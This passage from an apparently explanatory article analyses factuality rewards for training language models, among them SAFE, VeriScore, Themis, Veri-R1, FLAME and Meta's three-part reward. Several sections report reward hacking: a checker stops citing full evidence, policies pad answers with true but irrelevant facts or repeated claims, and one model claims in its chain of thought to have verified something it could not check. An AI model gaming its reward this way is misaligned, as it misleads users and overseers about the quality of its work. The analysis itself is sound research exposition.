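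Such cases were probably common. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that the freelancers had marked unsupported, and seven had been marked that way only because the information was missing from Wikipedia, including one about an actor's donations to charity. Some of SAFE's advantage must therefore come from searching the whole web instead of one encyclopedia, so a fair comparison would give the freelancers a search engine too.

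The result also implies that SAFE was wrong on at least roughly 7% of all claims, because it was not right in 24 of the 100 sampled disagreements, and disagreements made up 28% of claims. The true rate would be higher if SAFE and the freelancers made the same mistake on any other claims.

Several kinds of error arise before the search. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, although the prompt was designed for biographies. On other kinds of text, it extracts opinions, private experiences ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). It also splits too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the basic fact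 is right, the answer gets credit for it several times. The relevance check sometimes discards claims that a search could have verified. As with every checker of this type, the search may also miss the page that would settle a claim, or the language model may misread what it finds.

### VeriScore and the meaning of "unsupported"

Song and colleagues tried to fix the list of claims itself with VeriScore, a checker that extracts only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and so on are needed to identify it. The model reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can work out what words like "it" and "his" refer to while extracting the claim, without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It found three verifiable claims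 per hundred sentences in stories written by GPT-4, compared with more than two per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books.

Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts. Of their 360 judgements, only 26 favoured SAFE. The comparison may have put SAFE at a disadvantage, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the trivia the annotators complained about. VeriScore has no relevance check. It would drop the claim about the candle at Harrow Point but would probably keep the one about the herring.

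For the search, VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects up to ten Google results, each with its title, link and snippet (the line or two of text shown under the link). A language model then compares the claim with these snippets. It does not open the pages. To find out what verdicts this evidence allows, Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the same search results:

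| Verdict | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55.0 |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8 |
| Unsettled, because the results don't cover part of the claim | 128 | 40.0 |
| Unsettled, because the results conflict | 7 | 2.2 |

Because contradictions were rare, the researchers merged them with the unsettled claims into a single "unsupported" category. This simplification is reasonable for comparing models, but it matters a great deal for a reward, because the evidence did not decide 135 of the 144 claims that lose the policy credit. A policy trained on this score learns to say what Google's snippets confirm, which is related to telling the truth but not the same.

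Complex claims are the hardest to check. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists. A checker can split it into the victory and the reputation and find support for both, but that leaves "solidified" unchecked. If it keeps the claim whole, it needs a source that makes the same connection, and it often won't find one in a snippet. The claim about the gale at Harrow Point has the same structure. A checker that splits it may accept a false claim, since the gale and the lighthouse could both be real but unconnected, while one that keeps it whole may penalise a true account that no web page gives.

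VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and Chen and colleagues at Meta made it part of a live training reward, after speeding it up considerably. (*VeriFastScore* (2025) is another faster version.)

### Reward models that decide when to search

All three tools apply the same procedure to every answer. This is wasteful for a request such as "Write a limerick about a lighthouse", and it doesn't assess clarity or usefulness. A reward model already scores overall quality, so another approach is to give it a search engine and train it to decide when to search.

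In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) built such a model, Themis, on the open model Vicuna-7B. It can use seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, Wikipedia and Google Search, and it works through five stages before scoring an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what the particle physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, and the answer to be scored is that it discovered the Higgs boson.

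1. Thought: the model writes that it needs to verify the discovery.
2. Action: it calls Google Search with the query "Did CERN discover the Higgs boson in 2012?"
3. Observation: the search returns a passage confirming the discovery at CERN in 2012.
4. Rationale: the model writes that the result confirms the answer.
5. Reward: a final layer of the network converts everything so far into a number, here 6.96.

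Three false answers, among them that CERN had ended the world, scored between −21 and −25.

Themis learns to rank answers and to write out its checks at the same time. For a question $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the ranking loss is that of an ordinary reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

The full loss adds terms for predicting the text of the checks:

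$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RM} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathcal{L}_{tool}(t) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{obs}(t)\right) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{rationale}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tool calls, and the terms in the bracket cover the thoughts and calls, the returned results, and the rationale. With $\alpha = 0$, the model is an ordinary reward model. The training examples came mostly from GPT-4, which wrote the thoughts, tool calls and rationales, while people ran the tools. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers for several of the tools.

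Averaged over all the tools, Themis picked the better answer in 93.3% of test pairs, against 75.6% for the same base model without tools. But the average hides a weak result for search:

| Kind of question | Without tools (%) | Themis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Translation | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google Search | 72.4 | 64.9 |

Themis did worse on the Google questions than the model that looked nothing up. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for Google questions only, the order reversed, with 76.1% for Themis and 65.1% for the model without tools. The test had only 134 Google questions, so each gap amounts to ten or fifteen answers and is not very solid. The perfect score for weather is less impressive because the correct answers came from the weather tool itself and the wrong ones were altered copies.

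Li and colleagues attribute the poor result for Google to the mixture of sources in the data, much of which came from Reddit. A simpler reason may be that the Google pairs were WebGPT's comparisons, in which raters gave an overall verdict on two answers that might both be accurate. Even when a search confirms that an answer is right, it can't always show which of two acceptable answers a rater preferred.

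In another of the paper's examples, Themis endorses a whole answer after checking only part of it. Someone asks why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer defines the theory and adds that consumers benefit from it. Themis searches for "What is Supply-Side economics?", finds almost the same definition, describes the answer's accuracy as "unquestionable" and gives it a score of 38.81. The search result confirmed the definition but not the benefit to consumers, and it didn't address why people defend the theory. Splitting the answer into claims first would have exposed this gap.

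Themis can also end up without evidence. In one case the Wikipedia tool returned an error, and the model rejected the answer anyway. It happened to be right, but it was relying on memory, as a reward model without tools does.

The researchers used Themis as the reward in what they call a preliminary reinforcement learning run. On 200 test prompts, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the ordinary reward model in all four domains, by an average of 32% according to the paper. The domains included arithmetic, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of searching alone.

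### Adding a checker to a preference score

In Themis, a single network determines how much a factual error should count. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng et al., 2025) instead presents RewardAgent, a system that combines an ordinary preference reward model with two separate verification agents, one for factual correctness and one for whether the answer followed the user's instructions. A router chooses which checks to run, and a component called the judger merges their results with the preference score.

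The invented scores from the earlier GRPO example show what a separate factual signal can do. Suppose that a checker adds two points to any answer with the right date:

| Answer | Judge's score | With checker | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, right date | 8.1 | 10.1 | +1.06 | +1.40 |
| Detailed, wrong date | 8.0 | 8.0 | +0.94 | −0.19 |
| Short, right date | 6.5 | 8.5 | −0.94 | +0.19 |
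| Short, wrong date | 6.4 | 6.4 | −1.06 | −1.40 |

Now both true answers gain probability and both false ones lose it, and the detailed true answer still ranks first. If the bonus were one point instead of two, the detailed false answer would still rank above the short true one. Someone has to choose the size of this bonus, which search results can't determine.

Peng and colleagues used their combined reward to choose among several candidate answers and to build preference pairs for DPO. They report that it clearly outperformed other reward models, but they also call its verification agents far from perfect, since the system averaged only 72.5% on tests of reward models. OpenReward, also from 2025, is a similar reward model for long answers that calls external tools to gather evidence before judging them.

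### Training the checker itself

Most of these checkers rely on prompts or on imitating a stronger model's verdicts. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a checker by reinforcement learning. The checker receives a claim, writes a plan, and searches a collection of documents up to three times, reasoning about the results after each search. It then gives a verdict (supported, contradicted or unsettled) and lists the passages it relied on.

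A reward for correct verdicts alone would invite guessing, since one guess in three is right. He and colleagues therefore used datasets in which people had marked the passages that settle each claim, and rewarded the checker for finding them. If $E_{pred}$ is the set of passages the checker cites and $E_{gold}$ the set that people marked, the evidence reward is the overlap between the two:

$$R_{evidence} = \frac{|E_{pred} \cap E_{gold}|}{|E_{pred} \cup E_{gold}|}$$

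Missing passages and superfluous ones both lower it. The total reward is

$$R = w \cdot R_{label} + R_{evidence} + R_{format}$$

where $R_{label}$ is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{format}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The weight $w$ withholds credit for lucky guesses. For claims that are really supported or contradicted, it is 1 if the checker cites all the marked passages, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For unsettled claims it is always 1, because there is often no evidence to find.

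Suppose that two passages together refute the 1871 date: one says that sailors knew the Harrow Point lighthouse as the North Light, and the other says that the North Light was first lit in 1868. The correct verdict is "contradicted", and a checker with a valid layout could earn the following:

| Verdict | Passages cited | Verdict reward after weighting | Evidence reward | Total with layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
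| Contradicted | Both | 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Contradicted | Both, plus an irrelevant one | 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Supported | Both | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Contradicted | Only one | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The checker earns less for a correct verdict based on half the evidence than for a wrong verdict based on all of it. The researchers had reason to be this strict. When they removed the weight, the Qwen version of the checker began citing the full evidence much less often after about sixty training steps, because it could earn the reward for verdicts without doing the whole check. So the checker can learn to hack its own reward before anyone uses it to train another model.

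Training improved the share of correct verdicts on all five test sets for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. GPT-4o, without this training, serves as a comparison:

| Test set | Before training (%) | After training (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 | 61.1 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 62.8 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| SciFact | 54.4 | 63.4 | 75.0 |
| HOVER | 62.3 | 63.7 | 73.6 |

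The trained checker was still wrong on about three or four claims in ten. The data were also easier than ordinary claims, because He and colleagues had kept only the roughly 70% of examples that GPT-4o got entirely right when given the evidence.

The gains were larger under a stricter measure that generally requires both the right verdict and exactly the right passages. On FEVER, a set of mostly short claims, the score rose from 19.0% to 49.1% overall and from 1.7% to 46.7% for contradicted claims, which are the most important ones for a reward to catch. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the trained checker scored 90.3% on unsettled claims but only 14.8% on contradicted ones. More than half of its improvement on SciFact came from unsettled claims, for which the test didn't require the full evidence.

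The untrained models with seven and eight billion parameters labelled claims as unsettled less often than their three-billion-parameter counterparts did, and the larger Qwen often labelled unsettled claims as contradicted. A reward that included this error would penalise true statements for being hard to look up.

He and colleagues tested their checker on ready-made claims and a fixed collection of documents. They did not use it to reward a policy, and they note that the real web is far larger and keeps changing. Their method also needs people to mark the right passages in advance, which is feasible for a training set but not for every claim a policy might make. Once trained, the checker can judge a new claim without those marks, but then nothing confirms that it cites the right passages.

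## What happens when a model is rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported?

A checker such as VeriScore measures the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, which can then serve as the reward. Models trained this way make fewer unsupported claims, but they can also raise the share by saying less or by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Researchers have spent much of their effort on preventing these shortcuts.

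### Preference pairs from a fact-checker

The early methods worked offline. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced one, FactTune, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* and tested it on Llama models with seven billion parameters. For each of 296 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies, scored each against Wikipedia with FActScore, and paired every biography with every other, giving 45 pairs per person. In each pair, the biography with the higher precision became the chosen answer for DPO and the other the rejected one. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

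They also built a version that looks nothing up. It turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer that question 20 times, and uses the share of answers that agree as the score. The table shows the results for Llama-2 on people and conditions that were not in the training data:

| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Precision (%) | Medical: correct / wrong claims | Precision (%) |
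|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5 |
| FactTune, scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3 |
| FactTune, scored by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4 |

In biographies, both versions removed more than half of the errors, but only the one that consulted Wikipedia also added true claims. Since the two versions differ only in the score, this is fairly direct evidence that looking things up helps.

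FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test result, so the model might have learned only to score well on it. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to count the errors in answers from the Llama-1 version. The share of claims these evaluators judged correct rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies, as large a gain as FActScore had measured. For medical answers, it rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, about two-thirds of the gain FActScore had measured. The evaluators worked from a Wikipedia article chosen by the researchers, and Wikipedia was also FActScore's main source. Tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated them less conversational in most comparisons, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

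In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from biographies to general instructions. A request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't need fact-checking, so they first had the model sort instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't. For each factual instruction, they sampled four answers and paired the most precise with the least precise. They dropped a pair if one answer followed the instruction much better than the other, and mixed the remaining pairs with ordinary preference pairs.

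A pilot experiment by Lin and colleagues explains why these methods train on the model's own answers. They gave a small Llama-2 model access to retrieved documents, which raised the precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. When they then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote unaided, its precision without documents fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When the model wrote both biographies in each pair without documents and FActScore ranked them, precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. The researchers think the document-based biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so the training encouraged it to write unfamiliar details. A factuality reward of this kind seems to work mainly by changing which partly learned facts a model states.

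DPO compares whole answers, so a false sentence in the chosen answer becomes more likely along with the true ones. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) addressed this by also labelling each sentence, counting it as good if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. The model was trained on these labels and a label for the whole answer using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text instead of a pair. With a single round of training, leaving out the sentence labels lowered F1@100 from 77.1 to 73.1. *Mask-DPO* (2025) keeps the pairs but learns only from the correct facts in the chosen answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

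### Why the more precise answer tends to be shorter

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were supported in 100-word biographies, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the supported share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

One possible cause is that early mistakes lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by falsifying the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and letting the model continue. The remaining sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). A long preceding text did not by itself reduce accuracy either. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. The researchers conclude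 that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then runs out of it.

The Harrow Point lighthouse shows what this does to a reward. Suppose that the policy could make five claims about it, and that each has the following invented chance of being supported:

| Claim added | Chance that it is supported (%) | Expected precision of the answer so far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First lit in 1868 | 95 | 95 |
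| Built of granite | 90 | 93 |
| First keeper was Thomas Vane | 60 | 82 |
| Original lamp stayed until 1954 | 40 | 71 |
| Built after a gale wrecked three boats | 10 | 59 |

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the new claim is more likely to be supported than the earlier ones are on average. A policy rewarded for precision alone therefore does best by giving only the claim most likely to be supported, such as a year. In preference pairs, the chosen answer will often be the shorter one, which is why Chen and colleagues at Meta matched the answers in each pair for length.

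*FLAME* shows the effect in a large model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of the model trained on general preferences:

| Training | Precision on biographies (%) | Correct / wrong claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 27.1 |
| General preference pairs | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0 |
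| Factuality pairs only | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8 |
| Both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 | 51.7 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made biographies about a fifth shorter than training on general preference pairs did. Each biography had eleven fewer wrong claims and about five fewer correct ones, and the model's answers had a lower win rate with the judge. Using both kinds of pair restored the win rate but lost about half of the gain in precision. Lin and colleagues got better results by also changing the imitation stage, so that the model imitated its own answers to factual questions instead of human ones. The final model reached 47.9% precision with a win rate of 51.2%.

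Shorter answers aren't always a fault, though. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the *FLAME* model gave a relatively short answer, while the model trained on general preferences gave a detailed one with many errors. When asked about the well-known actor Ji Sung, both gave detailed and mostly correct answers. Users should want a model to say less when it knows little, but rewarding precision also encourages it to leave out things it knows fairly well.

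Huang and Chen guarded against this by labelling whole answers by F1@100 instead of precision, counting an answer as good if it scored above 0.75. At a precision of 77%, that takes about 73 supported claims. After training on these labels, Gemma-2B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long (135.1 claims, up from 66.8), while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Its F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, almost entirely because the answers made more claims. The longer answers suited the test prompts, which asked for as many details as possible. With Llama-3 8B, which already wrote long answers, the same method raised precision from 71.9% to 78.5%.

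### A reward with three parts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Chen and colleagues at Meta moved this kind of checking into online training. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, their reward is

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{ref}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The first term is factual precision with one added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third equals $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and zero otherwise. An answer that breaks the required layout, a chain of thought followed by a final answer, gets −1 instead.

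Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They first looked for fact-seeking questions in records of real chatbot conversations, but a language model couldn't pick them out reliably. Instead, they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using real user requests and fact-seeking questions as examples. One was "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?"

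They used 3,000 of these questions for a warm-up stage. The model wrote ten answers to each question, with a chain of thought, and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the policy wrote four answers to each question. A version of VeriScore rebuilt to run fast enough for live training extracted the claims from each final answer and checked them with Google Search. The original Llama model then wrote its own answer to the question and judged whether the policy's answer was better.

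Nothing checked the chain of thought. In one published example, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model wrote in its chain of thought that an address should be correct because it had "verified it before", although the model could not look anything up.

### What the first term rewards

Adding one to the denominator changes more than the case of an empty answer. Compare three answers:

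| Answer | $F$ | $T$ | Plain precision | $F/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both supported | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ten claims, eight supported | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The same ten, plus ten true but irrelevant claims | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Plain precision ranks the two-claim answer first, but the Meta version ranks it last, because an answer with $n$ claims scores only $n/(n+1)$ even when every claim is supported. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the first term therefore favours more claims even when $\lambda$ is zero.

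The incentive is easy to work out exactly. Suppose that the policy could add one more claim, which has a probability $p$ of being supported. The expected first term changes from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, and this is an increase whenever

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

A claim is worth adding if its chance of being supported exceeds the answer's current score. For the five possible claims about Harrow Point, the expected score is 0.48 after the first claim, 0.62 after the second, 0.61 after the third, and lower after that. The policy therefore does best by giving only the year and the building material.

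The rule applies whatever the claim is about. The answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.73, so adding a claim about the lighthouse with a 60% chance of being supported would lower the expected reward. Adding that lighthouses help ships to navigate would raise it, because that claim is almost certain to be supported. The safest way to increase the reward is to add things that everybody knows. Repetition can also work if the checker counts the same fact twice. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect factual precision.

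Chen and colleagues saw this happen in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered to explain immigration law and listed many correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and almost entirely true, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

Evaluations of ordinary models give little warning of this problem. Zhao and colleagues removed the relevance check from their checker, partly because they found no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. That was reasonable for GPT-4o, which had not been trained against their checker. A policy rewarded for each supported claim may learn to produce such statements even if the model it started from never did.

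### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the trained model on the six sets of questions they had used for the reasoning models. They used the original VeriScore, which relies on different language models from the fast version, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of the starting model. The figures are averages over the six sets:

| Model | Factual precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
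|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| After the warm-up | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Warm-up and offline DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Warm-up and online GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The warm-up, in which the model imitates the most precise of ten answers, again raised precision but reduced the number of supported claims. GRPO then raised both. Compared with the starting model, the final model makes about five more supported claims per answer and 11 fewer unsupported ones. Its answer about Bellevue Hospital leaves out the founder and annual number of emergency visits that the starting model invented, and correctly adds the street address.

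Online training with GRPO barely improved precision over DPO, but it did improve detail and the win rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision, while GRPO's reward also included a relevance term. When they ran GRPO on the first term alone, it reached 69.7% precision, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. With a similar aim, online training was therefore moderately better than DPO on all three measures, but the relevance term accounts for most of the difference in win rate.

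On Factory-Hard, a set of questions that people selected to be difficult, the model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The much larger DeepSeek V3 scored only 22.3% and 10.9. This is strange, because a small model can't have learned so many obscure facts from 4,000 questions about everyday subjects. It may have learned to leave out its guesses, which would explain the precision but not the extra supported claims. Some of those could be facts that it knew but had previously omitted. Others may be well-known facts about neighbouring subjects, as in the answer about Leon Wildes. The win rate of 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets, is consistent with that. On three of the other sets the win rate was between 50% and 53%, so the average of 54.4% is above 50% mainly because of LongFact (65.2%) and biographies (59.8%).

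### Turning the terms on and off

To see what each part of the reward does, Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights:

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
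| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main results come from the model with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the detail term from its reward. Two parts of the reward remain, and the $T+1$ in the first encourages the model to give more detail.

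With the first term alone, the number of supported claims in Chen and colleagues' table rose by more than a quarter, even though they warn that a reward for precision alone can make answers much shorter. This is probably because the extra one in the denominator removes the advantage of a very short answer. The win rate still fell to 43.5%, which the researchers read as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant. The win rate alone can't establish this, because a judge may dislike an answer for other reasons, such as the stiffer style that Tian and colleagues noticed.

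The evidence for padding is stronger when the reward includes the detail term but no relevance term. A model that says more normally becomes less precise, as GPT-4o did. Here both precision and detail rose, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. Judged on precision and detail alone, this model would be picked as the best in the table. It made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. That would make about 95% of the additional claims supported, from a model that started at 45%. It is hard to see how the model could do this with facts that answer the question. Chen and colleagues examined the answers more closely and found that it had inflated its score with general statements that were true but less relevant.

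The size of the jump is puzzling, because a weight of 0.01 is tiny. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, it lowers the minimum chance of support at which another claim is worth adding from 73% to 72%. The paper gives one result for each reward and doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so some of the jump may be chance. A weight of 0.1 lowers the minimum to 65%, which fits the rise in unsupported claims in the last row. That model makes 88% more supported claims than it did at the start, but its win rate is below half even with the relevance term. The researchers consider both models with win rates above 50% reasonable choices, depending on how much extra detail a user wants.

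### How far the relevance term protects the reward

The relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points over precision alone, while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. But with $\mu = 0.1$, the term can add at most 0.1 to the reward, and padding can add more than that.

If the judge prefers the unpadded answer from before, with eight supported claims out of ten, to the reference, the answer's reward is 0.73 plus 0.10, or 0.83. If adding ten true but irrelevant claims means the judge no longer prefers it, the answer loses the 0.10, but its first term rises to 0.86, so its total reward is still higher. Seven irrelevant claims are enough to raise the total, while six leave it slightly lower. Because the judge gives only a yes or a no, an answer that has already lost the comparison can take on more padding without further penalty.

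The trained model did better than this calculation might suggest, perhaps because training moves in small steps. A policy that starts by adding one or two irrelevant claims may lose the 0.10 before it reaches ten. The result also depends on how the judge treats padding, and the judge in training was the original Llama model, which is small and may not detect when an answer drifts off the subject. The researchers chose it for convenience and did not test stronger judges. In their own rerun, Amatya and colleagues found that the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims because the precision term outweighed the relevance term.

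A larger $\mu$ would reduce what a model gains from padding, but it would also give more weight to a judge that checks no facts, moving the reward back towards the one that favours confident invention. The same trade-off arises in later designs. *Only Say What You Know* describes the detail and relevance terms as a defence against overly short answers, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality reward with a general preference score and a penalty for answers that are too long or repetitive. Another option is to stop counting claims and withhold the whole reward when the checker finds an error.

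Chen and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their evidence: no people checked the results, because of the cost. Automatic checkers and language-model judges supplied both the reward and the test scores, and the researchers say the policy may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They tried to limit this by using different models for training and testing. GPT-4o's verdicts suggest that the answers weren't better only by the small Llama judge's standards. The safeguard is weaker for factual precision, because both versions of VeriScore extract claims in the same way and rely on Google's results, so a policy that exploits either feature would score well on both versions. Tian and colleagues' small human check remains the better evidence that this kind of training reduces real errors, but it covered an older model, an offline method and two narrow subjects. Amatya and colleagues did not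 reproduce the Meta gains, though they ran only a tenth of the published training.

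## What happens when a single error costs the whole reward?

Because factual precision is an average, a policy can raise it by surrounding a false claim with true ones. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington published a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It gives an answer 1 if a checker finds no conflict with retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any, so adding true claims can't make up for an error the checker finds.

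### What counts as an error

The researchers gathered web pages for each prompt before training began. When the policy writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a retriever picks the eight passages from those pages that match best, written $C(x, y)$. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the policy, then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together, without splitting the answer into claims:

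$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction between } (x, y) \text{ and } C(x, y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its instructions list wrong dates, numbers, names, causes, sequences of events and attributions as errors. Paraphrases, reasonable inferences and omissions are acceptable.

The paper defines a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports everything, but its reward is less strict. The checker is told to give 1 to an answer that doesn't conflict with the documents, even if it includes information they don't mention. The five-claim answer about Harrow Point scores 0 because the year 1871 is wrong. With the year corrected to 1868, it scores 1, even though no page mentions the gale and the three herring boats. VeriScore would give the corrected answer 4/5.

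This leniency keeps the model from losing reward for a true claim just because the search missed the right page. But it also lets the model make up claims about subjects nobody has written about without losing reward.

In the earlier lighthouse example, both true answers now get a GRPO advantage of +1 and both false answers get −1, whether they are detailed or short. An answer's style can affect its advantage only by influencing whether the checker detects a contradiction.

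### The odds of a clean answer

Suppose that the checker catches every error, and that each claim is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. An answer with $n$ claims then passes with probability $0.95^n$, which is 60% for 10 claims and 21% for 30. Both answers have an expected precision of 95%, so a reward for precision would treat them alike. (Real errors cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so long answers should pass somewhat more often than this.)

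The same calculation for the five possible claims about Harrow Point, with the invented chances used before, looks like this:

| Claim added | Chance that it is right (%) | Expected precision so far (%) | Chance that the whole answer passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lit in 1868 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Built of granite | 90 | 93 | 86 |
| First keeper was Thomas Vane | 60 | 82 | 51 |
| Original lamp stayed until 1954 | 40 | 71 | 21 |
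| Built after a gale wrecked three boats | 10 | 59 | 2 |

Adding a claim multiplies the chance of passing by the chance that the claim is right. That factor is never above 1, so padding an answer with more claims can't raise the expected reward, however obvious the claims are. Dropping doubtful claims can raise it a great deal. Without the claim about the gale, the full answer is ten times as likely to pass. Dropping the claim about granite from the two-claim answer raises its chance of passing by only about a tenth.

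When a single error costs the whole reward, training most strongly discourages the claims the model is least sure of, and this pressure never stops. The reward alone is highest for an answer that says nothing, so the KL penalty has to keep the model from going silent.

How it does so follows from a standard result. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

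$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Since $r$ is either 0 or 1, the ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by the same factor. If the starting model wrote one true answer twice as often as another, the ideal policy does too. Chen and colleagues claim this property in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, where they say that training makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. A graded reward lacks this property. With $\beta = 0.001$, the weight used for the larger of their two models, a score difference of 0.01 would in the ideal case change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Any quirk of style that raises the score by 0.01 could therefore come to dominate the model's answers.

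Preserving the proportions among passing answers can still shorten answers on average, because short answers pass more often. If a model writes 10 claims half of the time and 30 claims the other half, each with the 95% chance from above, then 74% of its passing answers are short. The formula also describes a policy that can identify the passing answers to every prompt. A real model can't do this in areas where it never learned the facts, and can only rely on cues such as its own uncertainty.

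### What changed in Qwen3

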